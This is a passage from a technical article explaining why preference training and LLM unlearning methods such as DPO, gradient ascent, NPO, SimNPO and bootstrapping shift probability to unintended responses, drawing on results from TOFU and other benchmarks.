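| Never (rejected) | −0.35 | −0.522 | −0.026 |
| Yes | 0.70 | +0.529 | +0.053 |

"No" falls slightly and "Yes" rises, with about half of the gain coming from "No", the token that training is supposed to favour. The upward terms for "No" add up to 0.219, its similarity to "Never" subtracts 0.18, and the alignment of "Yes" with $d$ subtracts 0.07. If either subtraction were absent, "No" would gain.

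Changing the rejected token reverses the result. If the model instead learns to prefer "No" over "Yes", the difference is (1.5, −0.8), which points towards negation. The mass of "No" then rises by 0.222 and that of "Never" by 0.041, with both gains coming from "Yes".

The example leaves out an effect that favours the chosen token. Training the unembeddings adds a direct upward push on "No" of $(1 - p_w + p_l)\|h\|^2$, which is $0.2\|h\|^2$ in this example. This push outweighs the fall once $\|h\|^2$ exceeds about 0.16, although "Yes" keeps gaining until $\|h\|^2$ reaches about 0.66. The geometry therefore can make "No" fall but doesn't guarantee it. In a real network, the outcome also depends on how fast the earlier layers move the hidden state compared with how fast the unembeddings change.

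Small steps in the same direction add up. With fixed unembeddings $d$ never changes, so the hidden state moves in a straight line and the probabilities after any amount of training follow exactly:

| Sum of the steps $c$ | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.029 | 0.166 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.384 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.002 | 0.658 | 197 |
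| 10 | 0.030 | 0.00001 | 0.970 | 2,283 |

The preference loss depends only on the last column, so it improves throughout. In the long run, the token best aligned with $d$ ends up with nearly all the probability mass, however unlikely it was at first. Squeezing instead moves mass to whichever token was already the most likely.

Opposites can gain probability because subtracting the rejected unembedding removes what the two tokens have in common. The resulting $d$ may be almost perpendicular to the chosen unembedding, and since directions among unembeddings often encode meaning, it can point towards unrelated or opposite words. In all six pairs that Razin and colleagues examined, across three models, the perpendicular part of $d$ was larger than the part along the chosen unembedding. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the part along "No" had length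 0.16. That ratio doesn't predict how much damage training does, however, because the same pair had one of the smallest falls in the experiments that follow.

### Training on a single prompt

Researchers have attributed the fall in the probability of chosen responses to several causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similar responses, the initial fine-tuning, multiple training samples, limited model capacity and the squeezing effect. To test how many of these are needed for the fall, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt with single-token answers.

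Razin and colleagues took their prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can endorse or reject. In a talk on the work, they give the example of asking the model whether it would say that bad deeds are sometimes necessary for important goals. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one pass over 1,000 such prompts. The labels for statements that endorsed this attitude were "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", picked at random, and the labels for the rest were "Yes" and its synonyms. They then trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt. They made ten runs per pair of answers and kept those in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five per pair.

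Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The table sorts notable gainers into these two categories. A leading space, marked ␣, makes a word a different token.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Benign gainers | Catastrophic gainers |
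|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes, ␣yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No | Yes, ␣Yes, ␣yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | ␣Yes, ␣yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, ␣No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, ␣yes, ␣Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, ␣Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

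The pattern fits the theory. Other spellings of the chosen answer gained probability when the two answers were opposites, and words with a different meaning also gained when the answers were near synonyms. The falls in probability don't require a large dataset or long responses, since they occurred with one prompt and one-token answers.

The table makes the falls look more lasting than they were. Each figure is the largest drop between any two steps, averaged over the runs, and the drop often followed an early rise. In four of the six pairs, the chosen token was more probable after the full 100 steps than at the start in every run the researchers kept. "Sure" in Llama-3-8B, for example, ended 0.86 above its starting probability on average. Razin and colleagues formally define likelihood displacement by the change from start to finish, and by that definition it did not occur in these four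 pairs.

OLMo-1B's jump to "Yes" was also temporary. Five steps into training it to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 probability on average. By step 25, "␣no" had gained 0.90, and by step 100 "␣no" and "␣No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44. The mass had moved from the opposite of the chosen answer to respellings of it. The straight-line calculation suggests that "Yes" may have led early because it started with more probability, and that "␣no" may have overtaken it because it had better alignment. The early stage still matters, because ordinary preference training passes over each prompt only a few times.

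Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without the initial fine-tuning, and the chosen token's probability still fell at some point for every pair. The drop therefore doesn't require that fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning does affect where the mass goes. When OLMo-1B was trained without it to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no token with the opposite meaning was among the main gainers. In Gemma-2B, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average by the fifth step. When they restored the initial fine-tuning and used IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-probabilities, OLMo-1B's probability mass again moved first to "Yes" and then to "␣no".

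Some pairs of single tokens behave differently. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The chosen label became more likely, as it would if the hidden state were fixed.

### From single tokens to full responses

Yuan and colleagues then added words to both labels. With "Positive sentiment." as the chosen response and "Negative sentiment." as the rejected one, the chosen response lost log-probability, and it lost more when they added "based on my judgement" to both. The words after the label are identical in the two responses, so DPO raises their probability in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one.

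The sum of these effects depends on the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $g_w$ and $g_l$. One DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by about

$$c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big),$$

so the chosen response falls when the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. Yuan and colleagues measured the gradients token by token. Those for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for identical words were strongly aligned. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives separately that similar responses can make the chosen one fall after a DPO step.

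The same overlap can also raise the probability of the rejected response. Mouiche and Bahi note that the inner product is often positive because the responses share a prompt and a vocabulary. When their modified loss weakened the downward push on unlikely rejected responses, the upward push on the chosen response sometimes exceeded that downward push. In two LLaMA-7B configurations, the log-probability of the rejected response rose by 0.08 and 2.17.

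Razin and colleagues extended their theorems to responses of any length. The effect of the unembeddings remains for the first token at which the responses differ. A new term compares the hidden states along the chosen response, $h_{w,k}$, with those along the rejected one, $h_{l,k'}$. The chosen log-probability falls more the larger this term is:

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\; h_{w,k} \cdot h_{l,k'} \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\; h_{w,k} \cdot h_{w,k'}.$$

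Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response. Each coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and compares the model's prediction errors at two positions. It is positive if the errors are alike, for example if the model underestimates the same word at both. When $\alpha$ is positive, similar hidden states across the two responses lower the probability of the chosen one, while similar hidden states within the chosen response raise it.

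These theorems use a strong simplification, the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden state of every string as a separate parameter that training can adjust freely. Two different prefixes then affect each other only through the unembeddings they share. In a real network, changing the hidden state for one prefix also changes it for others. The theorems also describe the change at only one instant of training with very small steps, so they don't predict how far a fall will go or whether it will reverse.

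For long responses, the theory predicts falls in probability better than it predicts which responses will gain. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of any third response changes. The change depends on how that response's hidden states align with those of the chosen and rejected responses, but the formula's coefficients can be positive or negative, and the researchers found no general way to predict the sign. As a partial rule, sharing a prefix with the chosen response generally raises a response's probability, and sharing one with the rejected response lowers it.

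Training pairs from other prompts can also move the mass. Razin and colleagues showed, for single-token responses, that training on one prompt's pair can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen token. This can happen when one prompt's chosen token is the other's rejected one, but also when the pairs have no tokens in common. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "No", while another prompt's pair prefers "Sure" over "Maybe". If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" as an answer to the first prompt, the second pair lowers the probability of "No" for that prompt and encourages mass to move to "Sure". This requires the two prompts' hidden states to have a positive inner product, as they did for every pair of prompts the researchers checked in the Persona subset, in all three models.

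### The CHES score and its test

The coefficients in the long-response theorem are awkward to interpret, but Razin and colleagues found that over 69 percent of them were positive on average across their models and datasets. They therefore set them all to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big(\sum_k h_{w,k}\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h_{l,k'}\Big) - \Big\|\sum_k h_{w,k}\Big\|^2.$$

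A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen one. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. The score captures only the hidden-state part of the theory. If both responses are single tokens, both sums equal the hidden state of the prompt, so the score is always zero and can't distinguish a preference for "No" over "Never" from a preference for "No" over "Yes".

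To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a set with human judgements. They took subsets of 512 pairs at the bottom of the ranking, around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and at the top. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO for one epoch and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states and by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Earlier researchers had linked edit distance to the fall.

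On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the order of the outcomes exactly in every model. The probability of chosen responses fell sharply in the subsets with high scores and rose in those with low scores. With the other two rankings, it rose in almost every subset, and the few falls were small. The researchers reported similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Edit distance may be a poor measure of similarity here because it ignores what the model has learned. Two answers can share few words and still produce similar hidden states. Shared wording can matter in controlled cases, such as Yuan and colleagues' sentiment labels, which differed by one word, but ordinary preference data varies in many other ways.

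Length is a more serious complication. More than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden states from different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. If every position had the same hidden state $h$, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score $10{,}000\,\|h\|^2$, and swapping them would give $-20{,}000\,\|h\|^2$, regardless of their content. Real examples show the same tendency. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B was a braiding tutorial with 268 tokens in the chosen response and 564 in the rejected one. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B was a recipe for crab bisque with 508 tokens in the chosen response and 16 in the rejected one.

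The percentile test used this version of the score and didn't compare it with a ranking by difference in length, so some of the score's success could come from length alone. Razin and colleagues also define a normalized score, which divides the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length. It is zero for both pairs in the extreme case above. They used the normalized score to filter safety data and prevent a loss of refusals.

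## Gradient ascent, collapse into gibberish, and the slower push of NPO

The calculations so far mostly cover one update or a few, but unlearning repeats the same negative update on the same text, often for several passes over the forget set. Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. After enough steps, a model's general abilities can drop quickly towards zero and its answers can turn into gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

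Much of the evidence comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data). Because no other text mentions these authors, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

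### A loss with no floor

Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p$, which can't go below zero, but gradient ascent minimizes $\log p$, which has no lower limit. When the text has a probability of 1 in 22,000, $\log p$ is about −10, and a further fall to −100 or −1,000 makes no difference that a user would notice.

The gradient doesn't vanish as the suppressed token becomes unlikely. In the free-logit calculation, the change per step in the token's log-probability approaches $-\eta(1 + S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. Since $S$ is at most 1, each further step lowers the log-probability by between $\eta$ and $2\eta$.

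Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, blame a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, which is very large for tokens the model has already forgotten. But the gradient of $p$ with respect to the logits contains a factor of $p$ that cancels it, so the push on the logits stays roughly constant.

Even a constant push is harmful when examples share weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which multiplies an input $x$ by one weight vector per label. Once the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, the gradient for that label's vector is approximately $x$, so each step still subtracts $\eta x$.

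Suppose the same label is correct for another input, which has an inner product of 0.1 with $x$, and both inputs have length 1. When the label's logit has fallen by 10 on the forget example, it has fallen by 1 on the other input. If training continues until the logit has fallen by 100 on the forget example, nothing visible changes there, but the logit on the other input has now fallen by 10, which divides the odds of the correct label by 22,000.

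Wang and colleagues measured this kind of damage in Llama-2-7B during about 60 steps of gradient ascent on TOFU. To estimate how much each step harms other data, they took the dot product of the unlearning gradient and the gradient of the loss on that data. The harm to retained data was similar in size and timing to the effect on the forget set, and peaked between steps 20 and 40. It then faded in most layers but stayed large in the output layer, which holds the unembeddings. The researchers suggest that this layer keeps rescaling its outputs to lower a loss that has no minimum.

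### Why one word can take over

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10 percent of TOFU. Before unlearning, the model answered a question about one author's parents by saying that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. Afterwards, it answered "always always always" and kept repeating the word. All three benchmark measures they applied gave 0.00, which counts as complete forgetting.

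Squeezing at a single position doesn't explain this word. It favours the token that was already most likely, and "always" is an odd way to begin an answer about someone's parents. The shared output layer offers a possible explanation. If the hidden states stay fixed, one step of gradient ascent over the whole forget text changes the unembedding of token $i$ by

$$\Delta v_i = \eta \sum_u \big(p_i(u) - \mathbb{1}[y_u = i]\big)\, h_u.$$

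Here $u$ runs over the positions in the text, $h_u$ is the hidden state at a position, and $p_i(u)$ is the probability of token $i$ there. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_u = i]$ is 1 where token $i$ really comes next and 0 elsewhere. Now take some new context, and suppose its hidden state has the same positive inner product $\kappa$ with every $h_u$. The logit of token $i$ in that context changes by

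$$\eta\kappa\Big(\sum_u p_i(u) - n_i\Big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the token occurs in the forget text. So a token's logit rises if the model expects the token more often than the forget text contains it. As training drives down the words of the forget text, some other token gets ahead. Once that token has nearly all the probability at nearly every position, its logit rises at close to the maximum rate in every similar context. The model then writes it after any prefix, including a prefix made of the same word.

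This is a sketch, since real inner products vary and the hidden states also change during training. It doesn't predict which word will become most probable. But it fits the persistent activity that Wang and colleagues saw in the output layer, and Razin and colleagues' finding that hidden states from the two responses of a preference pair almost always had positive inner products in Llama-3-8B.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. The tests added "I don't know" as an extra option in a fixed position, and some models trained with gradient ascent or related methods picked it very often. Shuffling the options lowered the rate towards chance, because those models had learned to favour a position in the list regardless of which option was there.

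### How NPO weakens the push

Negative preference optimization keeps the downward push but scales it by how far the text has already fallen. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the text's probability relative to the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right].$$

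Unlike the GA loss, this one has a floor: it approaches zero as $r$ does. The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta \log r = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and for a single text the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log r = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

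The last factor is the GA gradient, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each text. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 1 at the start, about 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, and about 0.013 after a fall of 50. (A nat is one unit of natural-log probability.)

| Fall in log-probability (nats) | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
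| 1 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.538 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 0.755 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

The left-hand column stays close to 1, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the NPO gradient becomes the GA gradient as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The fall is summed over the whole text, so the same total means a larger drop per token in a shorter text. Fifty nats spread evenly over a 100-token answer is half a nat per token, which would lower a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.55. Over a 10-token answer it is five nats per token, which would lower the same probability to 0.006.

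To see how much the weight slows training, suppose each full-strength step lowers the log-probability by one nat. Gradient ascent then needs 10, 50 and 100 steps to lower it by 10, 50 and 100 nats. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ needs about 14, 760 and 110,000 steps for the same falls. NPO never completely stops lowering the log-probability, but further progress soon becomes too slow to matter.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression with two labels. They take $n$ forget examples $x_i$ in at least $n$ dimensions and run plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The theorem assumes that:

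- the matrix of inner products between the examples is invertible;
- the starting weights have bounded length, and the examples have lengths between two positive bounds;
- any two different examples are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most a constant divided by $n$;
- for NPO, $\eta$ is at most 1.

After $t$ steps, the distances from the starting weights then satisfy

$$\|\theta_{\text{GA}}^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X} \asymp \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \|\theta_{\text{NPO}}^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X} \asymp \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(1 + C\,\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big).$$

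The symbol $\asymp$ means that upper and lower bounds of this form hold, with constants that don't depend on $t$ or $n$. Gradient ascent moves away linearly and NPO logarithmically, which is what "exponentially slower" means here.

The norm with subscript $X^\top X$ measures how much the logits have changed on the forget examples, so the theorem doesn't directly address damage to other data. It also can't show where the mass goes, because with only two labels, any mass that leaves one must move to the other. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of gradient size and so partly undoes a uniform shrinkage of the gradients.

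### Why the weight doesn't choose a destination

The NPO weight is a single positive number for each text that scales the push on the unwanted tokens and the side effects on all other tokens equally. A step on one text therefore moves probability mass in the same direction as gradient ascent would. All the earlier results about a single negative update still apply, including the threshold that another token's probability must exceed to gain mass.

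With one forget text and very small training steps, NPO follows exactly the same path through weight space as gradient ascent, but more slowly. If each method trains until the text's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, the two models are identical and give every alternative answer the same probability. Stopping gradient ascent at the right moment would therefore work as well as using NPO.

With many forget texts, NPO differs from gradient ascent with a single stopping time because it slows down on each text at a different time. Wang and colleagues found that NPO tends to give larger weights to texts whose removal does little harm to retained data. This protects the model, but those texts also contribute less to forgetting, and the researchers found cases in which the weights were poorly assigned.

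Choosing which text becomes more likely requires another term in the loss. For safety training, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines NPO on harmful answers with ordinary training on refusals, to make refusals more likely.

### NPO on the invented authors

TOFU scores a model on two measures, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one score near zero pulls the result close to zero. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a model that was never trained on the forget set. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true answer, all adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value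 from a statistical test of whether the two models' truth ratios could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

This measure penalizes both too little forgetting and too much. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 1 percent of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then declined drastically. Adding a retain term, the ordinary training loss on the retain set, didn't prevent this. At 5 percent, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 percent, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed 0.05 while largely preserving utility, and at 20 and 30 percent it was the only method that passed 0.05.

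For forgetting 50 percent of the data, the standard combination reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. With the weight of the retain term raised to 5 for forgetting 50 percent and to 12 for forgetting 90 percent, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55 in both cases.

The retain term seems to help with forgetting as well as protect other answers. On the 10 percent forget set, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retained biographies preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. This fits their example answers, in which the model wrote fluent sentences on the usual template with the wrong details. If they are right, the retain data helps determine where the probability mass goes, even though it contains none of the forgotten questions.

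### Three changes to the recipe

Later methods mostly differ in what they multiply the GA gradient by and in what they add to it.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, is gradient ascent plus a retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{RT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{RT}}$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The forget part still has no floor, and Li and colleagues note that it tends to dominate the updates.

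In weighted gradient ascent (WGA), Wang and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the weight is treated as a constant within each step, $\alpha = 1$ gives the gradient of $p$ itself. They used values of 5 and 7. With $\alpha = 5$, a token at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59 and a token at 0.5 gets only 0.03, so the push nearly ends once a token's probability falls to 0.5. They describe this as a form of early stopping. They also tried applying the NPO weight to each token separately, which they call TNPO.

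SimNPO removes the reference model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, point out that NPO's weight is close to 1 for every text at the start, so the first epoch resembles gradient ascent and can already damage the model. They also found that NPO forgot short answers less well than long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. Their method uses the average probability per token, $q = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and with its default settings the weight on the GA gradient becomes

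$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1 + q^\beta}.$$

A long answer gets a smaller weight, and the push fades as $q$ approaches zero, whatever $q$'s starting value. Fan and colleagues compared the methods on forgetting 5 percent of TOFU, with a retain term added to both NPO and SimNPO. The last column measures word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
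|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| GA | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

GradDiff's retain term preserved most of the utility but did not improve forget quality. NPO and SimNPO lost only about 0.05 in overall utility, but their overlap on retained authors dropped by almost half. The overall score understates this loss because it also includes good scores on real authors and general facts.

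### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues' own comparison favours token-level weights. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5 percent of TOFU, with a KL term that penalizes changes from the reference model's distribution on retained data. Extraction strength, their measure of how much text the model still holds, started at 0.83 for the retained data and 0.77 for the forget set. After training, the retained and forget scores were 0.03 and 0.00 under GA, 0.17 and 0.08 under NPO, and 0.47 and 0.01 under WGA.

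WGA beats NPO on both counts by that measure but loses to it on forget quality, where both methods score far below the 0.05 threshold. Fan and colleagues had reported a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on the same share of the data, but with a different retain term and other settings. A ranking on TOFU can therefore depend on the tuning and on whether success means removing the text or matching a model that was never trained on it.

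Rankings of SimNPO vary as well. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods in a common framework and ranked SimNPO first, though they warn that their ranking procedure has limitations. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model and lose much of their utility, even with a retain term. SimNPO's loss has a lower bound but does not depend on the original model.

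Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, tested the methods on hazardous biology questions with Zephyr 7B and on knowledge of the Harry Potter books with Llama 3.2 3B. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25 on both MMLU and the biology test. The methods were baselines for the researchers' own proposed method, but they tried several settings for each baseline and reported the best.

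| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU after biology | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU after Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| GA | 24.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| WGA | 24.6 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| GA with KL term | 62.8 | 57.3 | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 63.2 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 59.5 |

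Gradient ascent alone reduced scores on both hazardous and general knowledge to the level of guessing. A model that had collapsed into repeating one word would get the same scores, so low accuracy on the biology test doesn't distinguish forgetting from collapse. Adding the KL term preserved general knowledge, but gradient ascent then removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge. NPO barely changed the biology score, with or without the KL term. Models trained with WGA kept most of their general knowledge after unlearning Harry Potter but none of it after unlearning biology, so WGA's weighting doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

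Models trained with NPO can still produce gibberish. Fan and colleagues saw repeated text in some of their answers on TOFU. Gu and colleagues trained models to unlearn hazardous biology and found severe losses of utility across the whole gradient-ascent family, which they say includes NPO and SimNPO. When they asked an NPO model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the model produced repeated, abnormal tokens. In other cases, models trained with NPO still produce fluent paraphrases of the text they were supposed to unlearn.

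## What unlearned models say instead

An unlearned model that stays fluent is harder to judge than one that has collapsed into repeating one word, because a fluent answer could be the old fact in other words, an invented fact, or a refusal. A test that checks only for the original wording can give all three a low score.

### Paraphrases that pass the usual tests

Li and colleagues used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10 percent of TOFU, then asked it what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the dataset's fictitious authors, usually writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered that she writes her books in English to reach a broad, global audience. Afterwards, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

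The standard scores suggested that the unlearning had worked. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the truth ratio, inverted so that lower means more forgetting, from 0.63 to 0.34. Word overlap with the original answer, measured by ROUGE-L, had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Here that sequence is "writes", "in" and "English", or 3 of the original's 15 words if the author's hyphenated name counts as two. ROUGE-L weights every word equally, so "English", the fact the model was supposed to forget, counts no more than "in".

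Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. They also saw it in Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked for another book by Xin Lee Williams, the unlearned model still gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", although the probability of the original sentence had fallen to 0.17.

### Which responses gained probability

To test whether the paraphrases were exceptions, Li and colleagues collected responses from the original model with beam search, which builds several responses at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. They split the responses by probability into a high band (the top 20 percent), a middle band (the next 40 percent) and a low band (the rest). A language model then rated how close each response was in meaning to the answer the model was supposed to forget.

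The high band was closest in meaning. The NPO model's own answers were slightly less similar than the high band but more similar than the middle band. Answers from a model retrained without the forget set were much less similar.

The researchers also tracked each band's log-probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the high band's log-probability rose at first while the target's fell. Gradient ascent later pulled the high band down too as the model broke, but under NPO it stayed high. The NPO weight may explain the difference, since slower updates can keep the model in the first phase for most of training, while gradient ascent soon leaves it.

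These results seem to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's finding that no rewording of the rejected response gained probability under DPO. The starting points probably explain part of the difference. Their rejected responses were mostly unlikely to begin with, so pushing them down moved probability mass to the model's most likely outputs. The TOFU model had almost memorised its target, so the target was itself the most likely output, and pushing it down moved mass to the next most likely ones, as in the five-step softmax example.

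The experiment can't show whether the high band gained because its responses were likely or because they resembled the target. After a model memorizes one wording of a fact, its next most probable answers tend to be near copies, so likely responses also tend to be similar ones. Separating the two explanations would require testing likely responses that are unrelated to the target, or unlikely ones that resemble it. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to likelihood, and their remedy depends on that explanation, since a method that suppresses likely responses could miss an unlikely paraphrase.

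### Suppressing the model's own alternatives

The remedy is to suppress both the target and the model's other high-confidence answers, which Li and colleagues call its beliefs. The method, bootstrapping (BS), has one version that works on tokens (BS-T) and another that works on whole sequences (BS-S).

BS-T replaces the single unwanted token $y_u$ at each position $u$ with a mixture:

$$t_u = (1-\lambda)\,e_{y_u} + \lambda\, q_u, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u \sum_i t_u(i)\,\log \pi_\theta(i \mid u)\Big].$$

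Here $e_{y_u}$ has a one at the unwanted token and zeros elsewhere, and $q_u$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the push goes to those tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives gradient ascent.

At a single position, this formula does less than it seems to. With free logits, a step changes the logit of a likely alternative $i$ by

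$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P_k}\Big),$$

where $P_k$ is the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. Under gradient ascent the change is $\eta p_i$. So the alternative's logit still rises, only more slowly, unless $\lambda$ is larger than $P_k$. The best settings on Llama 3.1 8B were $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, and a language model's ten most likely tokens normally hold far more than 20 percent of the mass. When they hold nearly all of it, a BS-T step is almost exactly a gradient ascent step multiplied by $1-\lambda$.

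In the experiments, however, the high band's log-probability fell steadily under BS-T. Something this calculation leaves out must explain the drop, such as updates spreading between positions or the optional temperature that smooths $q_u$.

BS-S targets paraphrases more directly. It samples several confident responses to each forget prompt and adds them to the texts the model should unlearn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{FG}}),$$

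where $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{FG}}$ holds the sampled responses and $\mu$ sets their weight. The inner loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss, and BS-T worked best. The researchers resampled during training, so a paraphrase that gains mass can become a target in turn.

They compared the methods on forgetting 10 percent of TOFU and added a retain term to each. The forgetting score combines four measures of memorization, inverted so that a higher score means more forgetting. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's rating of fluency.

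| Model | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
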